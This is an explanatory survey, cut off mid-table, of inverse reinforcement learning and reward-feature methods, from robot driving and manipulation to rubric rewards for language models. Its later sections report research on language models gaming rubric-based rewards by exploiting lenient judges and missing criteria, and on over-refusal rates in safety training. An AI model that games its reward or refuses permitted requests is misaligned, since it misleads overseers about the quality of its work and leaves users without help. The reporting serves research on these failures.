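The score is high when the demonstration sits near the top (g is small) of a sharp peak (h is large).

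Suppose a driver makes one choice, how far across the road to drive, and ends up 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane and 2 metres from the line in the middle of the road. If the reward is −w times the squared distance from the lane's centre, the best weight is 2 and the log-probability is −0.73. If the reward uses the squared distance from the middle line, the best weight is 0.125 and the log-probability is −2.11. The lane's centre fits the driver's position better, and we could compare the two features without computing a policy.

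The approximation also allows for experts who are only locally optimal. A skilled driver may take every turn perfectly and still follow a poor route. Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated navigation task. The reward features were a grid of 25 bump-shaped functions and the squared size of each action. Their method learned the correct policy from paths that no small change could improve, even when a completely different path would have been better. Maximum entropy IRL, which they ran on a grid of states, failed to learn it from such paths, no matter how many they supplied.

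They also simulated robot arms with up to eight links, the longest of which had 16 state variables. Their method's rewards were about as good for the longest arms as for the shortest, while maximum entropy IRL became impractical beyond two links. In a driving simulator, they learned three driving styles from human demonstrations. The learned aggressive style closely matched the human driver's average speed (158.1 km/h against 158.2), but the learned tailgating style was slower than the human driver (97.5 km/h against 115.3).

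The method needs features with useful derivatives. The feature 1/d, where d is the distance to the car ahead, has a nonzero slope at every distance. A feature that is 1 below ten metres and 0 otherwise has a slope of zero on both sides of the threshold, so it adds nothing to g or H and its weight can't be learned. This excludes the yes-or-no features that FIRL and BNP-FIRL depend on. The method also discards information because it considers only paths close to the demonstrated one. If a driver takes the coast road instead of the motorway, the method learns from how they drove along the coast but not from the choice of road.

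Levine and Koltun still had to supply the features. A nonlinear version of their method uses GPIRL's relevance weights and can work with simpler features, such as the position of the robot's hand. When good features are available, however, it needs more demonstrations than the linear version.

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) replaces the sum over all trajectories with a small set of alternatives. Each alternative is the best trajectory under the current weights, which makes it more informative than a random one. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the reaching movements that Hogan and Uno had each explained with a single cost. It fits seven candidate costs at once to recordings of 15 people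 reaching from five starting postures. Squared joint acceleration dominates the result, with a smaller contribution from changes in torque.

Mehrdad and colleagues conclude that one cost function can predict everyone's movements, and report an error in the joint angles 27 per cent lower than that of an earlier model fitted to each person. But the errors they list for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, against 15.7 for the earlier model, a reduction of 20 per cent. Their model also uses a new set of weights for every two recorded samples, while the earlier model's weights are fixed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra weights rather than a better choice of costs.

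### Deriving features from the expert's policy

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), do without a list of candidates. They first fit a policy with adjustable parameters θ to the demonstrations, simply by imitating them. If this policy is optimal, a tiny change in any parameter should leave its value unchanged, so the gradient of the value must be zero:

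Σ d(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a) = 0

The sum covers all pairs of states and actions. The demonstrations provide an estimate of d(s,a), the discounted number of times the expert takes action a in state s, and the fitted policy provides ∇log π(a|s), the change in the log-probability of the action as θ changes. Only Q, the long-run value of each action, is unknown. The equation is linear in Q, so linear algebra gives a set of functions that satisfy it, and every weighted sum of those functions satisfies it too. The algorithm turns these value features into reward features by subtracting the expert's average value in each state from the value of each action there.

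The gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so the algorithm also uses second derivatives to choose weights for which the value falls steeply when the policy departs from the expert's.

A driver who chooses a speed v once, from a bell curve centred on 25 metres per second, shows how this works. To keep the algebra short, consider only rewards of the form w₁v + w₂v². If the curve has centre θ and standard deviation σ, the expected reward is

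w₁θ + w₂(θ² + σ²)

Its slope at θ = 25 is w₁ + 50w₂, which is zero only if w₁ = −50w₂. Apart from a constant, the reward is then w₂(v − 25)², so the gradient condition reduces the two features to one, the squared difference from 25 metres per second. The second derivative, 2w₂, must be negative at a peak, so the reward penalises any departure from that speed.

This also shows the method's main weakness. If the driver kept to 25 metres per second only because of a slow lorry ahead, and the policy didn't account for the lorry, the algorithm would still infer a preference for that speed. Metelli and colleagues count it as an advantage that their features always include rewards under which the fitted policy is optimal. But if such a reward can be found for any policy, as with Kreindler and Jameson's quadratic costs, finding one isn't evidence that the policy serves a sensible goal.

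The designer still chooses the form of the policy. Each extra policy parameter can add an equation that rules out some of the possible rewards. Metelli and colleagues prove that in a finite problem even the most flexible policy leaves at least as many independent value features as there are states. They also say that a policy with many parameters may lead to overfitting, and that a simpler one encourages generalisation.

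For continuous states, the algorithm calculates its features only at the states and actions in the demonstrations, and interpolates between the nearest ones elsewhere. The researchers tested this on a problem similar to the mountain car, with 20 demonstrations from an expert who acted at random 10 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning found a good policy in fewer iterations with the derived reward than with the true one, probably because the derived reward reflects the long-run consequences of each action. However, fast learning doesn't show that the reward matches what the expert wanted. An interpolated table is also much harder for a designer to read than a short formula.

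### Polynomials as candidate features

Baimukashev and colleagues returned to selecting from a list of candidates, but generated the list automatically. It contains each state variable, its square, and every product of two different variables. For d variables, that makes d + d(d+1)/2 features, or 27 when d = 6, far fewer than a grid of bumps would need.

They justify this choice with a short proof. If the learner matches the expert's average for every feature on the list, it matches the average of each variable, E[s], and of each square and product, E[ssᵀ]. The covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the variables and the covariances between them, is

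cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ

Both terms on the right match, so the covariances match too. For example, if an expert's speed averages 20 and its square averages 425, the variance is 425 − 400 = 25. A learner that alternates between 10 and 30 has the same average speed, but its squared speed averages 500, so it differs from the expert on the second feature.

Matching means and covariances doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. An expert who drives at 15 in town and 25 elsewhere, for equal amounts of time, has a mean speed of 20 and a variance of 25. A learner whose speed varies in a bell curve around 20 can have the same mean and variance, yet often drive at speeds the expert never uses. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that adding cubes and higher powers would give a closer match. The proof also applies only to the full list of features, because the learner no longer has to match the averages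 of those the algorithm discards.

### Ranking candidates without training a policy

To select from the list, Baimukashev and colleagues take the logarithm of the maximum entropy formula:

log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) − log Z

They treat Z as a constant. The log-probability of a trajectory should then rise and fall with the totals of the features in the reward. The algorithm uses this to rank the candidates:

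1. Place a small bell curve on every state in the demonstrations and average the curves, which gives an estimate of how common each state is.
2. Multiply the estimates for all the states in a demonstration, and take the logarithm of the product.
3. For each candidate feature, measure how closely its total follows this logarithm from one demonstration to the next.
4. Keep the features with the closest relationship, and fit their weights by maximum entropy IRL.

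The measure in step 3 is the F-statistic, which for a single feature is

F = (n − 2) × r² / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and n the number of demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, a correlation of 0.1 gives an F of 2, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 66. Only step 4 involves training policies, and it happens once. The time taken by the ranking grows in proportion to the number of candidates, not the number of possible subsets.

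The researchers tested the method on three standard control tasks. Pendulum is the swing-up task described earlier. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole balanced and earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. In Acrobot, a two-link arm must swing its tip above a certain height and loses 1 for each step until it does. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, which the researchers also used to score the learned policies:

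| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Reference agent, trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

CartPole is the only task where selection clearly raised the score. On Pendulum, the scores for the hand-picked, full and selected lists are too close to tell apart, since each is an average of ten runs and the reference agent's runs had a standard deviation of 89. On Acrobot, using all 27 candidates worked as well as selecting from them, and both took nearly twice as long as the reference agent to reach the target. On these two tasks, however, selection brought the states the learner visited closer to the expert's than the full list did, as measured by the Wasserstein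 distance, the average distance one set of points must move to coincide with another.

The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks, although the researchers had refined them by trial and error. The same researchers were also developing the alternative, so this was not a neutral test of hand-written features. Still, it shows how hard it can be to guess good features, even for a system as simple as a pole on a cart.

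### Is a common trajectory a rewarding one?

The ranking depends on several assumptions that are often false. One is that each state is independent of the one before, which is implied by multiplying the states' probabilities. Suppose half the demonstrations spend ten steps in room A and the other half spend ten steps in room B. Each room accounts for half of the states, so the product for ten steps in A is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.001, but the true probability is 0.5. A trajectory that switches rooms at every step also gets 0.001, even though no demonstration does this.

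Scoring features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. For example, a driver may like to go slightly faster than the car ahead. Suppose the other car's speed has a standard deviation of 5, and the difference between the two speeds is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 1. If the log-probability depends only on this difference, its correlation is about 0.2 with the driver's own speed and zero with the other car's speed. The algorithm would probably discard the other car's speed, and the reward could then no longer express the difference. The algorithm also keeps redundant features, because two nearly identical features both get high scores.

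The link between probability and reward is also weaker than the formula implies. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing through low positions before it can reach the top, so those positions may be common in the demonstrations even though each one is penalised. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), the formula also includes the probability of the starting state, so a trajectory can be common just because its starting state is common.

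Z isn't constant either if the demonstrations start in different places, as they did in these experiments. Suppose half start next to the goal and earn −1, and the other half start far away and earn −10. If the expert always takes the best path, the two trajectories are equally common, but their rewards differ by 9. When an expert is very consistent, most of the variation comes from the starting states, so the ranking may partly reflect where the demonstrations began.

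### Adding transitions and poor trajectories

Later the same year, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, dropped the independence assumption. They estimate the probability of each state given the previous one:

log P(ζ) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

In the example with two rooms, this gives the correct probability of 0.5 for staying in A and zero for jumping between rooms. Baimukashev and colleagues also add products of three variables to the candidates. With 17 state variables, the list has 1,139 features, far more than the 150 demonstrations. They argue that fitting all the features at once would overfit, so they continue to score each one separately.

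Another change was to include trajectories from a poorly trained agent and give them low log-probabilities. A feature can now rank highly if it distinguishes the expert from this agent, and not only if it varies among the expert's own runs. This should weaken the influence of the starting states.

The tests used four simulated robots that have to move forward, with 11 to 27 state variables each:

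| Robot | State variables only | Hand-picked | Selected | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |

The selected features scored highest of the three lists on every robot, though on Ant the scores varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance. The rewards had only 10 to 20 weights. These results are stronger evidence for selection than the earlier ones because the tasks are much harder. But the researchers don't report scores for the full list of candidates, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from selecting features and how much from including squares and products among the candidates. Estimating the joint probability of two successive states also means working in up to 54 dimensions, and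 150 trajectories cover very little of that space.

On HalfCheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward across 150 trajectories. The true reward depends on the distance moved and the motors' torques, neither of which is a state variable, so the algorithm had to use substitutes, including the forward velocity of the robot's front tip. Doubling the weight on this velocity in the reward raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. A designer can therefore adjust the reward by hand, although some of its other terms, such as a product of one variable with the square of another, have no obvious meaning.

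All the demonstrations came from trained agents, and the researchers haven't tested the method on real robots or people. Language models can also write rewards over the same kind of raw variables. In *GRACE* (2025), one wrote a reward for Hopper as a short program that favours values typical of the expert and penalises values typical of the learner.

### The fewest rewards, switches or features

Some researchers look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour, rather than scoring candidates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) automates the search for the λ that gives the simplest non-zero reward in a program like Ng and Russell's.

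*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, heads for water when it becomes thirsty, then goes home. One of its algorithms looks for the reward that explains the policy with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the final step, extending each interval for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain the policy within it, then starts a new one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prove that this method always achieves the minimum number of changes, and that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

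The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities. In tests on a grid of 25 squares with five changes of reward, the algorithm found all five when it had these probabilities. When it had to estimate them from demonstrations, it found about one change with 200,000 trajectories and needed eight million to find all five.

A second algorithm looks for the fewest features without a list of candidates. It arranges the rewards in a table with a column for each time step. The table's rank is the smallest number of features needed to write every column as a weighted sum of them. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the algorithm minimises the nuclear norm, a convex substitute that tends to give a low rank. In a test where the true features marked a home square and a water square, it recovered both accurately from the expert's exact policy. The learned reward also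 led to nearly optimal behaviour after the researchers added walls or squares where the agent could get stuck.

The rank doesn't determine the features themselves. "Home plus water" and "home minus water" can express the same rewards as "home" and "water", so the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The method is also of little use when the reward never changes, because every column is then identical, the rank is 1, and the only feature needed is the reward itself.

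These methods for finding simple rewards all require a finite set of states, so they don't yet work for continuous ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same restriction. Its algorithm chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration to learn as much as possible about the reward weights, and it needs substantially fewer demonstrations than a learner that can't choose the environment. For larger problems, the paper proposes taking the features from the last hidden layer of a neural network, so that the reward is still a weighted sum but nobody has to write its features.

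## Do neural networks make hand-written features unnecessary?

Wulfmeier and colleagues designed binaryworld to test a reward computed by a neural network. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, subtracts a threshold and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Later units take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs.

A few units are enough to express binaryworld's reward. Let n be how many of the nine squares are blue, and let hₖ be a unit that outputs n − k, or zero if that is negative. Then

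R = h₃ − 3h₄ + 3h₅ − h₆

is 1 when four squares are blue, −1 when five are, and 0 for every other number. The four units act as features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. But training adjusts the numbers inside the features as well as the weights on them, which Ng and Russell's linear program could not do.

### Passing the error back through the network

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the rest of maximum entropy IRL. Their method, maximum entropy deep IRL, repeats these steps:

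1. The network computes a reward for every state.
2. The algorithm finds the noisily rational policy for these rewards and works out how often it visits each state.
3. It subtracts these visits from the expert's.
4. It passes the differences back through the network to adjust the weights.

Each weight θ changes in proportion to

Σₛ (expert's visits to s − learner's visits to s) × ∂R(s)/∂θ

where the derivative measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the reward of state s. If the expert visits a square more often than the learner does, that square pushes up every weight that would raise its reward. In a linear reward, the derivative for a feature's weight is just the value of the feature, so the sum becomes the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that linear maximum entropy IRL is therefore the special case of a network with a single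 output unit connected directly to the inputs.

In the demonstrations used to test the method, 30 per cent of the actions were random. On binaryworld, with 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately and clearly outperformed the earlier methods. On objectworld it matched GPIRL, but only with more demonstrations, and it overfitted slightly more when there were many distractor colours.

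People had still prepared the inputs, which were the same colour distances and nine-square patterns as in the earlier methods. In a further test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a deeper network only a map of which object was on which square, and let it learn the spatial features. This network needed more demonstrations, but its results approached those with the prepared inputs. It could not have done better than the prepared inputs allowed, because the true reward was defined in terms of them. The method also has to find a policy over the whole grid in every round, so it doesn't extend directly to a robot arm.

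### Sampling trajectories for a robot arm

For continuous motion, the main obstacle is again Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. Finn and colleagues (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from samples. If the robot generates a trajectory ζ with probability q(ζ), then

Z ≈ average of exp(R(ζ)) / q(ζ) over the sampled trajectories

Dividing by q corrects for the robot generating some trajectories more often than others. Suppose there are two trajectories, with exp(R) equal to 4 and 1, so Z is 5. If the robot generates the first one 80 per cent of the time, every sample gives the right answer, since 4/0.8 and 1/0.2 are both 5. If it generates the first one 10 per cent of the time, a sample gives either 40 or about 1.1. The average is still 5 in the long run, but the average of a few samples could be far off.

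The best samples therefore come from a policy that favours high-reward trajectories. Guided cost learning trains such a policy alongside the reward function. The robot tries some movements, the algorithm uses them to improve the reward function, and the improved function guides the next movements. The method doesn't require known transition probabilities.

Finn and colleagues tested this on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. It had to place a plate gently in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. For each task, people guided its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations. An earlier method, relative entropy IRL, draws its samples from a policy that doesn't improve during training:

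| Task | Form of the reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | network | 0% | 100% |
| Almonds | network | 10% | 84.7% |
| Almonds | linear | 0% | 0% |

The linear version is a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their products, which resemble the candidate features that Baimukashev and colleagues later generated. It never succeeded at pouring. A linear reward might still work with features designed for the task, such as the cup's tilt once it is above the target, but such features can be hard to get right. When the researchers wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

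The researchers still had to prepare the network's inputs. For the plate, the inputs were the gripper's position, orientation and velocity relative to the correct slot, so the researchers had already built the goal of the movement into them. For the almonds, a separate network first compressed the camera images into a few visual features. Finn and colleagues also tried learning a reward directly from the pixels, but too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

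Two penalties narrowed the choice of reward. One favours rewards that change at a steady rate during a movement, and the other favours those that keep rising throughout a demonstration. The second suits reaching a target but not stirring a pot. Even so, the rewards for these tasks tended to explain the demonstrations only locally. When the robot reused its pouring reward for new cup positions without further learning, it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

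Networks are also harder to check than a list of feature weights. In simulated versions of such tasks, the reward networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. A designer can see that a collision weight has the wrong sign, but none of these parameters has such a clear meaning.

### Accurate rewards that lead to the wrong behaviour

A network can also rely on cues that merely accompany the goal, a problem known as causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion when it happens in a learned reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. If someone compares trajectories A and B, the model assumes that

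P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. Tien and colleagues generated 324 simulated trajectories of varying quality for each task and used the true reward to say which of each pair was better, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a network on these, then trained a robot on the network's reward:

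| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-link arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also scored these unsuccessful policies above the successful ones, so poor training of the robot does not fully explain the failures.

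In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly more common in the high-reward states in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The arm spun much faster than it ever had in that data, so this small effect produced a large reward.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The network had learned a reward something like −d instead of −|d|. The two are identical in front of the mouth, where most of the training data lay. But 20 centimetres behind it, −d is +20 and −|d| is −20. A designer who wrote "distance to the mouth" as a feature would have ruled out this mistake without noticing.

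The reaching robot performed much better when distractor features were removed, and it improved nearly steadily as more of them were taken out. Removing features didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is part of the true reward and the network had only learned its effect on the reward incorrectly.

Removing an input hurt performance even more. In a separate test of the feeding task, hiding the information about the food lowered the success rate from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information, so it was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

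### Would more data or regularisation help?

More data helped in some tasks. Raising the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 increased the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 per cent in reaching and from 0 to 1 per cent in scratching. On HalfCheetah, the network trained on 780 comparisons ranked a poor policy above a good one, while the one trained on 52,326 ranked them correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

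Regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated or extreme solutions, is another common remedy. The networks in these experiments already had a penalty on large weights, and training stopped once their predictions on separate data no longer improved. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for entering situations unlike those in the training data, but the robot performed even worse. Collecting new comparisons from the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds did not help either, though they describe this test as preliminary and still recommend data that cover more situations. Comparisons with the spoon behind the head would probably correct the feeding reward, but someone has to make sure the data include them.

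To scratch, the robot has to touch the right spot, move far enough between touches and not press too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but more data, a larger network and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a hand-written feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. They suggest using methods that learn such high-level features separately. Other researchers have used a robot arm to compare this approach with a neural network.

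### Named attributes for language models

Reward networks became common in training language models. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a network to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. These networks pick up superficial cues, such as an answer's length and formatting. Some researchers have therefore returned to rewards with features that people can understand.

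*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses a language model to score each answer on a list of named features. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which answer people preferred. The method uses the comparison formula above with a linear reward, except that a language model computes the features.

An algorithm can also produce the features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds 50 features for each of two datasets of human preferences. In one dataset, "includes educational content" has the largest positive weight, 0.283, and "implies a misunderstanding" has a weight of −0.215. In the other, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" has the largest weight, and "is longer and more detailed" has a weight of 0.170. Readable weights make it easy to notice when a reward favours length, but they don't prevent it.

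At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a linear reward to an ordinary reward network:

total reward = network's reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Most of the features φᵢ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. The researchers fit the weights so that better answers score at least 1 higher than worse ones, with a penalty for falling short, much as in maximum margin planning. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

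In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3 per cent of cases and unnecessary refusals in 97.0 per cent. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in 100 per cent of cases but unnecessary refusals in only 84.7 per cent. The combined score, which balances safety and usefulness, was 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second, but a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The features also depend heavily on the language model that judges them. The largest judged 93.6 per cent of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8 per cent.

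### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a checklist written for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions:

1. A stronger language model reads each question and a reference answer, and writes the criteria. There are 7.5 per question on average.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers chose the corresponding weights by hand: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
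3. The model being trained writes 16 answers to the question.
4. Another language model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
5. The answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
6. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (the correct formula and the recommended dose), three important ones (why only a partial correction is safe, the steps of the calculation, and the patient's data), one optional one, and one pitfall, about the risk of overcorrection. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A brief answer that gives only the formula, the dose and the warning scores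 2.9/5.3 = 0.55, even though it is the only one of the two that answers the question.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge model is given the whole checklist and produces a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, compared with using a judge that had no checklist. Its advantage over a judge that had the reference answer but no checklist was much smaller. The same language model judged answers in training and on HealthBench, so part of the gain there may come from fitting answers to that model's scoring. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice test.

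In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, rubrics written by a language model with access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9 per cent, compared with 34.8 for human-written rubrics and 32.0 for rubrics written without reference answers. Access to the reference answers apparently mattered more than who wrote the rubrics. Removing the importance labels made little difference, changing the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

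### What a rubric shares with a linear reward

In the version that adds up criteria, the reward is a weighted sum of features that equal 1 or 0. The average reward for a question therefore depends only on how often the model's answers pass each criterion:

average reward = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where pⱼ is the pass rate for criterion j. This is the identity V = w·μ, with pass rates in place of feature expectations. As with a missing feature, no choice of weights can make up for a missing criterion.

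Rubric training is not IRL, because it doesn't infer the weights from an expert's behaviour. Each question also has its own criteria, whereas a driving reward applies the same features to every road. The distance between two cars can be calculated from their positions, but a language model has to judge whether an answer meets a criterion. It can be wrong about whether an answer "explains" something, and the answer's wording can influence it.

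*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many answers but the bias doesn't, so training can increase the score by producing answers that the judge overrates.

### Lenient judges and missing criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems. They trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with a panel of three leading language models. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. In each stretch of training, the researchers looked at the medical criteria that the judge newly counted as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per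 cent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A typical error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

Missing criteria remained a problem even with a better judge. After the model's medical training with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's for 85.8 per cent of the questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

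About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The result fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of omitted attributes, although Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence on the cause is only correlational.

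Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In an experiment with expert-written criteria in *Autorubric* (2026), answers became 33 per cent shorter. But style, phrasing and format improved most, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria. An answer that misses the crucial decision can regain the lost points by meeting several easy criteria, as in the bicarbonate example. The experiments measured how much of a detailed rubric medical answers covered and whether they met physician-written criteria not used in training. Training on a weighted sum raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the physician-criteria score from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and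 failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. BNP-FIRL also constructs features this way, by joining simpler ones with "and". In the bicarbonate example, grouping the formula, the dose and the warning leaves the brief answer at 0.55 and lowers the one without a dose from 0.81 to 0.45.

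Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 with the wording of the rubrics unchanged. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter raised it only to 27.1. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the decline in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still explain the rest, since grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. The full method also cancels a group's points when an answer meets a set condition, such as delaying urgent care, and it reached 36.8. The answers were still about three times as long as the original model's, because points from different groups still add up.

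Training on a weighted sum also lowered the corresponding scores in science and dialogue, but raised them in writing, for reasons that remain unclear.

Others have changed the sum differently. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, cancels all other credit when a pitfall is confirmed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate an answer's overall quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. Models trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average than with standard training, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and science criteria. The statistical model assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, so it can't detect a fault that none of them covers.

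## Can teachers and language models supply the features that demonstrations lack?

People often can't write a missing feature as a formula, but they may be able to show it. Someone can hold a robot's hand above a laptop, where a spill would do the most damage, and move it away until the laptop is safe. A robot can learn a feature from a few such movements, and then needs only a weight for it. Language models may also supply features, because they can often predict from a task description what people will care about.

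### Teaching one feature at a time

Bobu and colleagues turned such movements into a method, feature expansive reward learning (FERL), which they published in 2021 and extended in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, its reward covers only the cup's height and tilt, and a person pushes the arm sideways. FERL then works as follows:

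1. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push, using the low-rationality test described earlier.
2. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for feature traces, which are paths along which the missing feature steadily falls. The person starts each one above the laptop and moves the arm away in a different direction.
3. A small neural network learns the feature from these traces.
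4. The robot adds the feature to its linear reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

The network learns from the order of the states. In any pair of states from one trace, the earlier state s should have a higher feature value than the later state s′. Training maximises the probability of the correct order:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

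This is the formula for comparing two trajectories, with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one of the experiments, contains 465 pairs of states, so ten traces give 4,650. The person never has to assign a number to a state, which people do unreliably.

The order of states within each trace doesn't determine how feature values compare across traces. For example, the network could give values from 5 down to 4 along one trace and from 1 down to 0 along another. FERL therefore assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, unless the person gives other percentages. For two starting states, or two final ones, training pushes the predicted probability that one has the higher value towards one half, which requires the network to give both states the same value.

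Order alone also doesn't determine the feature's shape. If d is the distance to the laptop, 1/d and −d both fall as the arm moves away, but they imply different trade-offs with the other features. The shape therefore depends partly on the network and on how the researchers trained it.

Experts taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values between them, and the network learned only its general shape. Networks that received both positions and orientations picked up accidental correlations, so the researchers had to choose which of the two to supply.

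Twelve people without experience of FERL then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network's (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from expert-taught features (p = 0.096), though a study of 12 people could easily have missed a real difference.

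### Did the taught features improve the reward?

The researchers compared FERL with deep maximum entropy IRL. The IRL method's reward network also received any features the robot already knew, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as FERL's traces.

| Features the robot started with | FERL with expert-taught features | FERL with novice-taught features |
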